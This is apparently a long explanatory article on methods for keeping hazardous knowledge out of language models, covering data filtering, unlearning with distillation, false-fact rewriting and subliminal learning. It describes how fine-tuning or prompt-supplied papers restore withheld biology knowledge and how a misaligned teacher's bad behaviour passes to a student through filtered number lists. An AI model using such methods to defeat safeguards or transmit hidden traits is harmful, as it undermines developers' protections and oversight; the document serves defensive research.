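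Deleting the unsafe pages made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model with no exposure to harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The test measures only whether the model is willing to help with such requests, not whether it knows enough to do so. Rewriting a page about biological weapons in a responsible tone won't keep a model ignorant of them if the rewrite preserves the facts.

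The standard tests show little evidence of lost facts. Average accuracy hardly changed when the researchers deleted the unsafe pages. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 35.2% to 34.6% after the deletion, and to 33.0% when they added the rewritten pages. These tests contain few questions about sensitive subjects, though, so they could miss a gap in a model's knowledge of lynching or the Holocaust.

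### Distilling a model with a suppressed skill

A developer can also keep the same documents but change what the model learns to predict. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. At each point in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student trains to match those probabilities instead of predicting the token that follows. If the teacher has no usable skill in a subject, its outputs should teach the student very little about that subject.

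*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the Lee and colleagues who studied duplicated text) tested this idea. Unlearning means training a finished model further to suppress something it can do, and a little fine-tuning usually reverses it. To see why, the researchers took a model that had a skill and trained it to match the outputs of a model that had never acquired it. Their outputs became almost indistinguishable, but the first model relearned the skill much faster than the second learned it. The first model's parameters still contained something useful that its outputs did not reveal. A student model with random starting parameters, trained to match the same outputs, learned the skill about as slowly as the model that had never had it.

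The main experiment replaced that ideal teacher with one that had gone through ordinary unlearning:

1. Train a model on both the withheld and the retained domain.
2. Suppress the withheld domain. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to give all next tokens roughly equal probability on withheld text, while it continues to predict retained text normally.
3. Train a student with random starting parameters to match the suppressed model's outputs on both kinds of text.
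4. Fine-tune the student on the withheld domain for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and record the fastest recovery.

One model had 100 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the withheld domain. The other had 300 million parameters and was meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The student still receives Korean sentences in step 3, but the nearly uniform probabilities it is trained to match contain almost no information about which word comes next.

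In arithmetic, the unlearning method MaxEnt lowered accuracy on the withheld operations from 86.8% to 1.3%, and on the retained ones from 87.5% to 79.5%. Fine-tuning quickly restored the withheld skills in the suppressed models, but the distilled students relearned them far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. Distillation depends on a good teacher, and the weakest result came from another unlearning method that left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the withheld operations and only 62% on the retained ones.

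Training a student from scratch is expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Lee and colleagues damaged the teacher's parameters and used distillation to repair them. The student starts from

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the teacher to overwrite. With α = 0 the student is a copy of the teacher, and with α = β = 1 it starts afresh. Higher values of α made relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the student was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. The developer also has to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, enough to run the unlearning step, whereas a filter has to judge all of it.

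Results were less favourable on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters, where the withheld domains were proxy knowledge for biological and cyber weapons. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, but the score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between safety and accuracy. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. The attacks on the smaller models were also short, at 500 steps, while the Deep Ignorance project, which mainly studies filtering, attacked its models for up to 10,000 steps.

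### Rewriting the facts to be wrong

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model on false versions of dangerous facts makes it safer than only leaving those facts out. The researchers used 6.9-billion-parameter models and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, rewrite scientific papers related to biological threats in two ways. The weak version replaced advanced terms, names and numbers with plausible but false ones and left common knowledge intact. The strong version kept each paragraph's subject but filled it with school-level biology used in the wrong places. In one example, anthrax, which is caused by a bacterium, became a "mitochondrial virus". The researchers mixed these documents into the last stage of pretraining.

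The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions. Otherwise they gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and they often raised the filtered models' scores in the withheld domain. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues because false statements shouldn't teach correct answers and a similar approach had worked in an earlier experiment at Anthropic.

O'Brien and colleagues offer two speculative explanations. First, the documents may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary of biology to guess better on the tests. A model can get 46% accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions used in this field by always choosing the longest of four answers. The researchers had removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain. Second, Claude rewrote each document separately, so different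 documents may have given the same virus different false properties, leaving the models no consistent false account to learn.

If the first explanation is right, the scores rose without any gain in dangerous knowledge. The second would explain why the false documents failed to help, but not why the scores rose. Another attempt would need a coherent set of false facts and a test whose answers are harder to guess.

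### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A rewriting or teaching model can also pass on a trait that nobody can find in its outputs. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded the 23% to 38% of answers that broke the required format, and the researchers fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*.

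Cloud and colleagues also tested a teacher that they had fine-tuned to behave badly in general. They removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but the student still acquired some of the bad behaviour. A content filter would pass this data because it contains no unwanted subject matter.

In these experiments, transfer required the student and teacher to start from the same model, or from models that behaved very similarly. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) sets out its core for a single training step. Suppose both models start with the same parameters and the teacher's then change by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the parameters into changes in the model's outputs on the number lists. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. The student's first step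 to reduce the squared difference is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

This is never negative, and is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the numbers. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, even though the training data have nothing to do with owls.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and only the second affects its preference for owls. Raising the first by 1 raises some output on the number lists by 1, and raising the second by 1 raises the same output by 0.5. The teacher's second parameter has increased by 1, so its output is 0.5 higher. A student that trains until it matches this output ends with its first parameter up by 0.4 and its second by 0.2, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The student has acquired a fifth of the teacher's change without seeing the word "owl". In a different model, a higher output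 might come with a weaker preference for owls, and the same training data would then have the opposite effect.

The guarantee covers only the student's first step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps need not continue in the teacher's direction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that the effect weakens when the student imitates only a few outputs.

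The theorem's condition also helps explain why distillation can remove a skill in one experiment and transmit a trait in another. Lee and colleagues' fully distilled student started from random parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It is less clear whether the theorem applies to a student that is a partly damaged copy of the teacher, because that student keeps some of the teacher's parameters. In *Safety Pretraining*, a Llama model rewrote the pages, and the model trained on them had a different design and started from scratch, so this kind of transfer seems unlikely there.

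### Follow-up work in 2026

Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary sentences, which are more typical training data than number lists. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it write multiple paraphrases of 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. When the animal was the dolphin, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, about 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

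When a model that preferred dolphins faithfully paraphrased claims that dolphins are vicious, training a student on the paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

Paraphrasing can also remove a hidden trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which paraphrasing a teacher's data, or shuffling its numbers, destroyed the signal. The two findings are compatible, because rewriting may erase traces of the model that wrote the text while adding traces of the model that rewrites it.

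Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love cats acts roughly like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations. Training the student on number lists the teacher had generated gave it a similar vector. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the preference it had acquired. Some instructions, such as one to love giraffes, had no usable vector and did not transfer.

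Blank and colleagues saw preferences pass to the student only with low-rank fine-tuning, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. The preference did not transfer when they trained all the parameters. Another group obtained the same result and called subliminal learning an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning, while Blank and colleagues regard low-rank training as part of how subliminal learning works. On either reading, these results suggest that the danger is smaller for developers who train every parameter.

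Traits may also pass between models that are not closely related. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different architectures. In their own experiment, the researchers tracked a preference for owls through a chain of models. Each student was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, fine-tuned only on filtered numbers from the model before it. The original teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%, compared with none of 300 answers from the model without fine-tuning. These figures may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of their three teachers for producing many number lists that passed the filter.

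The tenth student also showed how a test can miss an inherited trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction that precedes each conversation, the student stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activations were still shifted towards those of the owl-loving teachers. Adding this shift to the untrained model made it mention owls, even without the standard instruction.

A trait can spread without the student reading any of the teacher's text. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a judge model only scores the student's answers, and the student trains to earn higher scores. The judge's preference passed to the student. This transfer disappeared when the researchers removed the differences between the judge's scores and those of another judge, and they did not detect any transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

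Filtering by subject does not stop these transfers, so developers need other defences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight new fine-tuning tasks. It reports that its method, STIFLE, identified and prevented the transfer without harming task performance. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

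## Filtering documents out of a language model's training data

A developer who wants a language model to know nothing about a dangerous subject can delete the documents about it before pretraining. Unlike rewriting the documents, deleting them leaves no facts behind in milder wording. But a training set may contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so a program has to choose which ones to delete. Its mistakes determine how much the model still learns about the subject and how much harmless text is lost from the training set.

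### How a filter chooses what to delete

A filter needs a definition of the withheld domain, usually in the form of examples. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that test proxy knowledge for biological weapons. The questions come with two collections of scientific papers, 24,453 that contain such knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. In effect, the people who sorted the papers decided what the withheld domain included. The researchers acknowledge that a real developer would face grey areas, because much of biology has both harmful and beneficial uses, and that they did not try to resolve them.

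The next step is a blocklist of keywords. The researchers gave 15,231 of the withheld papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, and had it extract scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. In a second pass, the model checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers then discarded terms that appeared mostly in the general biology papers, which left 6,178. A program flags every document that contains at least two of these terms. This is fast and needs no graphics processors, but it is crude. For example, the program would flag a page of health advice about the Zika virus that used "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", which are both on the list.

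A trained classifier can then review the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, to estimate the probability that a document belongs to the withheld domain. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might have missed the same facts in a lecture or an exam, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 flagged web pages, which Llama had labelled as wanted or unwanted, to the training data. The classifier reads a long document in pieces and classifies it by the highest-scoring piece.

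The developer also has to set a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer unwanted documents but deletes more harmless ones. The researchers chose 0.0105, so the filter deletes a flagged document if the classifier gives any piece of it more than about a 1% probability of being unwanted. This removed about 5% of the documents in the last stage of pretraining, while a threshold of 0.5 removed only 2%.

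Finally, the developer replaces the deleted text. Otherwise the filtered model would train on less text than an unfiltered one, which could lower its scores for reasons unrelated to the filtered subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the remaining text slightly more than once, until they had processed as many tokens as the unfiltered model. For one of their filters, they also filled the gaps in the last stage of training with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

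### Why most deleted documents are harmless

A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it removes. A filter can have high recall and a low false-positive rate but poor precision, because unwanted documents are rare.

Suppose that 0.5% of 1,000,000 documents are unwanted, and that a filter has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 3%.

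| | Total | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Harmless documents | 995,000 | 29,850 | 965,150 |
| All documents | 1,000,000 | 34,600 | 965,400 |

Of the 34,600 deleted documents, 4,750 were harmful, a precision of 13.7%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.3% would raise the precision to 61%.

Losing 3% of the harmless documents could be serious, because the mistakes are likely to be concentrated in neighbouring subjects. If 40,000 of the documents concern biology or medicine, and the filter wrongly removes 20,000 of them, the model loses half its training documents in those fields. The filter also misses 250 unwanted documents. At the same rate, it would miss more than 100,000 in a collection of 410 million, about the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues used.

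Adding a classifier after the blocklist improves precision but lowers recall. Suppose the filter in the example is a blocklist, and a classifier restores 80% of the harmless documents it flagged but also 2% of the unwanted ones. The number of harmless documents lost falls to 5,970, and precision rises to 44%. Recall falls to 93%, because the classifier restores some unwanted documents and cannot find any that the blocklist missed.

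On a test set, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Neither figure applies directly to web text, because more than a third of the test documents were unwanted, a far higher share than on the web. Of the roughly 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, Llama labelled only about 11% as unwanted. This is a better estimate of the blocklist's precision on web text, and it is close to the precision in the worked example.

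The 98% recall figure applies only to scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The blocklist had already flagged every web page in the test set, so the test could not include unwanted pages that the blocklist had missed. The test did not measure recall on ordinary web pages, which could be lower, for instance where a writer explains a method in everyday language.

### The Deep Ignorance models

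O'Brien and colleagues measured the effects of filtering by training several models from scratch that differed only in their data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion included many scientific papers and examples of instructions, partly so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for the comparison to be useful.

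The researchers concentrated on two filters. The strong filter deleted every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the last. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the last stage it deleted only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejected, which were 4.96% of the documents in that stage.

| Accuracy (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
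|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld biology, four options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Withheld biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, 57 general subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Guessing gives 25% on both biology tests. The filtered models scored close to that when the answer options were hidden. With the options shown, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, and the weak filter reduced this to 9. The strong filter deleted more text but lowered the score slightly less. That difference is probably noise, since random variation on a test of this size is about 1.6 points.

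General ability changed little. The four general tests were MMLU, a test of physical common sense, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The model trained with the weak filter had a higher average almost entirely because it scored 7 points above the unfiltered model on LAMBADA. This is not good evidence that removing biology makes models better at reading, because LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers gave both models extra practice with multiple-choice questions. The test seems sensitive to details of training that have little to do with the filter.

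Filtering also takes little computation. Running the classifier on both stages, including preparing and training it, used 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. The weak filter used 0.61%. About 70% of the computation behind the 0.83% figure went to preparing the filter, which a developer has to do only once. Training a larger language model on the same text would take more computation, but filtering the text would not, so filtering's share should fall.

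The models were small and trained on much less text than commercial ones. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, and used their remaining computing power on filtered versions. These experiments cannot show whether a larger model would learn more from the unwanted documents that remain, or infer missing facts from the general biology it has learned.

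### A benchmark with a shortcut

A model can score 46% on the full set of multiple-choice questions by always choosing the longest answer, so a filter could appear to have failed even if it worked.

O'Brien and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. First, they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and the models still chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly. The remaining 868 questions are in the first row of the table.

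The removed questions may have tested some knowledge too. In one of them, each option is a complete statement about what a viral enzyme does, so a model that knows biology could pick the true statement without seeing the question. Accuracy on the 405 removed questions also fell from 73.3% without filtering to 49.1% with the strong filter. Deleting biology papers should have had much less effect if the models were only using the length of the answers. Removing these questions may therefore have discarded some real evidence that the filter works.

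The second correction never shows the model the four options together, so it cannot compare them. Instead, the researchers attach one answer at a time to the question and calculate the probability the model assigns to that answer's tokens, adjusted for length. The answer with the highest probability counts as the model's choice. The researchers had to leave out 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

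They also checked whether the filtered models scored low only because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both gained about 2 points on the biology questions and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model's low score is probably due to missing knowledge.

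### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and train it further. To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the withheld papers, the same collection the test questions came from. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

For comparison, they attacked an unfiltered model protected by circuit-breaking, which developers apply after pretraining. Circuit-breaking trains the model so that text about the withheld domain disrupts its internal representation but other text does not. A small amount of fine-tuning brought the model's score back to that of the unprotected, unfiltered model. Earlier protections of this kind had usually failed within a few hundred fine-tuning steps.

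The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning attack for much longer, but their scores still rose, as every model's did. At the end, their scores were noticeably lower than the unfiltered model's, so they were tamper-resistant by O'Brien and colleagues' definition. The researchers do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but they hope it will be enough to stop people who have little data.

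The difference was clearer after harmless fine-tuning. Companies often train open models further on their own documents. When the researchers imitated this with Wikipedia articles, circuit-breaking quickly stopped working. The filtered models' biology scores did not rise, because these models had no hidden knowledge of the subject for unrelated text to restore.

Ten thousand steps is many more than earlier tests used, but running them takes relatively little computing power. The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run a hundred steps could easily run several thousand more. They argue that good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers suggest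 that collecting suitable papers might cost tens of thousands of dollars.

How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. The papers in the experiment came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and an attacker would not need to write test questions. Hazardous material would probably be harder to collect than this harmless substitute. Later evidence from a related field is less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering can be reversed at relatively low cost in the models studied.

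### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's parameters, but the model can still use those facts if they appear in its prompt. To test how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of the abstracts of 1,000 withheld papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it.

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. The test imitates a search tool that always finds the right page, which is more help than a real search would give. Still, because many language models can now search the web, filtering pretraining data cannot by itself keep a model from using dangerous information.

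The researchers note that anyone who can find the right page could read it without a model, which limits how much the model helps. This argument is strongest when the page answers the question outright. A model may still help explain a difficult paper or combine information from several papers, but the test did not examine these tasks.

Circuit-breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with this protection often failed to answer even when the prompt included the abstract. Combining circuit-breaking with filtering gave the best overall results across the attacks, since filtering resisted fine-tuning and circuit-breaking resisted information in the prompt. However, no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

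A model's ability to use information it is given can be an advantage if the model runs only on the developer's servers. The developer could keep sensitive biology out of the training data, store it in a separate database, and give access only to researchers it has vetted. Everyone else would use the same model without the database.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic tested document filtering on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to detect harmful documents. The method that needed the least compute counted names from a list. Another used two language models, only one of them trained on harmful text, and flagged documents that the model trained on harmful text predicted much better than the other did. The two most accurate methods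 were Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what counts as harmful, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

They ranked five of the methods by F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96 and the small model 0.94, both measured on synthetic documents because the researchers had no labelled real ones. A high F1 score on a test like this can be misleading, because the score depends on the share of documents that are harmful. On a test set that is half harmful documents, the filter in the worked example would have a precision of 97% and an F1 score of 0.96. On the million documents, of which 0.5% are unwanted, its F1 score is only 0.24.

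Chen and colleagues used the small model because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole training set would have cost too much. They also tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with Claude. The language model trained on its output scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained without a filter, even though the two-step filter should have been more accurate. They suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic documents, and that written instructions may capture harm less precisely than labelled examples do. They also read samples of the documents the small model had flagged and found that these contained the kind of information they wanted to remove. This check can reveal poor precision but not poor recall, because it leaves out the documents that the filter missed.

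The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and only the margin above that counts as knowledge:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

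The filtered model lost one-third of the margin, a fall of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy. This is the "33%" reduction that Anthropic reports. Each accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the true reduction is probably between 28% and 39%. It may be a little lower than this range suggests, because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing results for several, which tends to favour thresholds that did well by chance.

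The same calculation for O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter gives a reduction of about half with the answer options shown and 84% with them hidden. This does not mean that their filter was better, because the two teams used different models, questions and subjects, and Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. In both studies, filtering lowered scores in the withheld domain without a clear loss elsewhere. At its chosen threshold, Anthropic found no significant drop on any of its tests of harmless abilities, including chemistry and biology questions.

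Chen and colleagues measured how much less the filtered model knew. They did not test how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model or supplying information in the prompt, which they left to future work.

### What developers disclose

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. The paper proposes removing single tokens because document filters can delete too much good text. Few of these developers describe their filters in detail. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at statements from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and found no precise information about what the developers had removed, how they had removed it, how much they had removed or how they had checked the result.

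OpenAI's disclosures for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, are among the more specific. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets.

Halving a dataset at random is a much weaker measure than filtering it. If each paper has an even chance of being dropped, a fact that appears in five papers has only a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of disappearing completely. The model will see the fact less often and may learn it less well, but will probably still learn it.

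More recent reports contain less about this subject. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in almost the same words. For each, it mentions several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification", but not what the classification was meant to find. A reader can't tell from these entries whether Anthropic applied the filter from its own experiment to any of the three.

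Whatever filtering Anthropic applied to the training data, it was not enough for the company to treat these models as harmless. Anthropic treats Sonnet 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it relies on other protections, including automated filters that screen for such requests during use.

Reflection, which builds open-weight models, is clearer about the limits of its filtering. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text. It plans to add filters for individual harms, which suggests that Beam had no dedicated filter for biological weapons. The section on filtering gives no figures for how much text the company removed.

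Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began in August 2026. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that providers must describe how they detect and remove illegal content, but that the Commission will not audit the content itself. A published virology paper is usually legal, so a provider could complete this part of the template without mentioning a filter for dangerous biology.

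Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, shows how little detail a developer can give on the form. Its answer on illegal content is one sentence that lists filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking, without amounts or error rates.

Researchers have begun to grade these summaries with a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives Claude Opus 5's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F. GPT-6 Astra's summary receives a C+ and a D+, while those for several smaller European models receive an A or A+ on both. The lab found 80 summaries but none for another 46 models that it believes need one, including gpt-oss. The grades cover the whole summary, so a good grade would not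 show that a developer's safety filter works.

An outsider can test a finished model but usually cannot tell what effect the filter had. A low score on dangerous biology could come from filtering, from later training that discourages the model from answering, or from a weakness in biology generally. To separate these causes, a researcher needs a matching model trained without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues published both kinds of model, along with their code, but commercial developers seldom have a reason to train an unfiltered copy, let alone release it. An outsider also cannot calculate the filter's precision and recall, which depend on documents that only the developer has seen.

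O'Brien and colleagues mention competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits as reasons developers keep quiet about their filtering. Safety is another reason, since the documents a good filter removes are the ones an attacker would want for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their own collection for this reason, even though it contained only proxy knowledge. But a developer could publish the share of text it removed, and the filter's precision and recall on harmless proxy documents, without releasing the removed documents themselves.

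## Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even if only one sentence in it concerns the withheld domain. A language model can learn from such sentences when the filter keeps the pages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text from which the developers had filtered out non-English pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000 of the text, remained in the English pages. One of its examples is an article in which a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum".

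That was enough for GPT-2 to translate a little. It scored 11.5 from French into English and 5 from English into French on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The same paper gives 33.5 as the best French-to-English score for a system that learned without translated examples. A document filter would have had to delete thousands of English pages, because of a few words in each, to remove this ability.

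*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, tests a filter that removes individual tokens from a document and keeps the rest. The aim is to remove medical knowledge, as a proxy for harmful knowledge, while retaining knowledge of biology, a nearby domain. The border between the two is partly a matter of definition. The paper counts virology, neurology and human physiology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics.

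The training data were educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu. According to Rathi and Radford's classifier, only about 23% of these pages contain no medical tokens, 37% are more than a tenth medical, and the remaining 40% or so contain a small amount. Their document filter flagged 18% of the pages, so at least 59% of all pages would have stayed in the training data with some medical text in them. Only about half the tokens on the flagged pages were medical, so the filter also deleted a lot of harmless text.

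### Labelling tokens with a sparse autoencoder

Training a token filter requires text in which every token is labelled, and people rarely label text that finely. Rathi and Radford got their labels from the internal activations of an existing language model, Gemma 2 9B, using a sparse autoencoder. It takes in the list of numbers that the language model computes for one token, and its code, unlike those of the autoencoders that rebuild images, is very long (about 16,000 entries) but almost entirely zeros. Each entry is called a feature, and because only a few features can be active for any token, many of them come to correspond to a recognisable subject, such as health in general or research on one particular drug.

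The labelling has four steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of each feature, based on the text that activates it. Descriptions that predict the feature's activity poorly are thrown out.
2. Another language model decides from the description whether the feature is medical. This left 600 medical features.
3. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are unusually active on it, meaning four standard deviations above their average.
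4. A token next to a medical one also counts as medical if at least one medical feature is active on it at all. This step repeats until no more tokens qualify.

Step 3 requires two features because a single broad one, such as a general health feature, may also respond to ordinary biochemistry. Step 4 extends the label from keywords to phrases. In "insert the catheter", "catheter" might be the only word to pass step 3. If a medical feature is weakly active on "the", step 4 labels that token too, and can then label "insert" as well.

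### A classifier that reads in both directions

Running a 9-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over the whole training set would take far too much compute. Rathi and Radford labelled 128,000 documents this way, about three-quarters of them academic papers, and used 8.2 million of the tokens to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run.

The meaning of a token often depends on what follows it. In "the virus spread quickly through the company's laptops", a language model that reads from left to right reaches "virus" before "laptops", the word that shows it isn't medical. The classifier therefore uses two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. For each token, it combines the two models' internal activations in a weighted sum and compares the result with a threshold, a method called linear classification.

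The final two-directional version, listed at 224 million parameters, worked better than a larger general-purpose model. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages, compared with 0.81 when ModernBERT-large, the 395-million-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for their document filter, supplied the inputs to the linear classifier. Half of the smaller model's pretraining text came from medical papers, which seems to have helped slightly. When Rathi and Radford filtered the same share of tokens with each of their classifiers, the more accurate classifiers also produced models that were worse at medicine for a given loss on non-medical text.

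### Skipping a token or replacing it

Once the classifier has flagged a token, the developer can treat it in two ways. Loss masking leaves the text as it is but ignores the model's error on flagged tokens. The training loss for a passage becomes

Σ (1 − mₜ) · [−log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gives it, and mₜ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 otherwise. In "after the surgeon placed the stent, the family drove home", the model gets no training in predicting "stent". It still reads the word when it predicts "family", so it can learn something about the company that stents keep.

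Removal skips the loss on flagged tokens, as masking does, but also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never sees "stent". This makes the sentence less coherent. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) shows that leaving such tokens in the input can matter, though its experiments used wrong words rather than hazardous knowledge. When the wrong words followed a predictable pattern, masking their loss repaired none of the damage, because the model still used them as context for every later prediction.

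### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on unfiltered data, document-filtered data and both kinds of token-filtered data. In a separate sweep at 521 million parameters, they varied the thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical papers, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology papers than document filtering.

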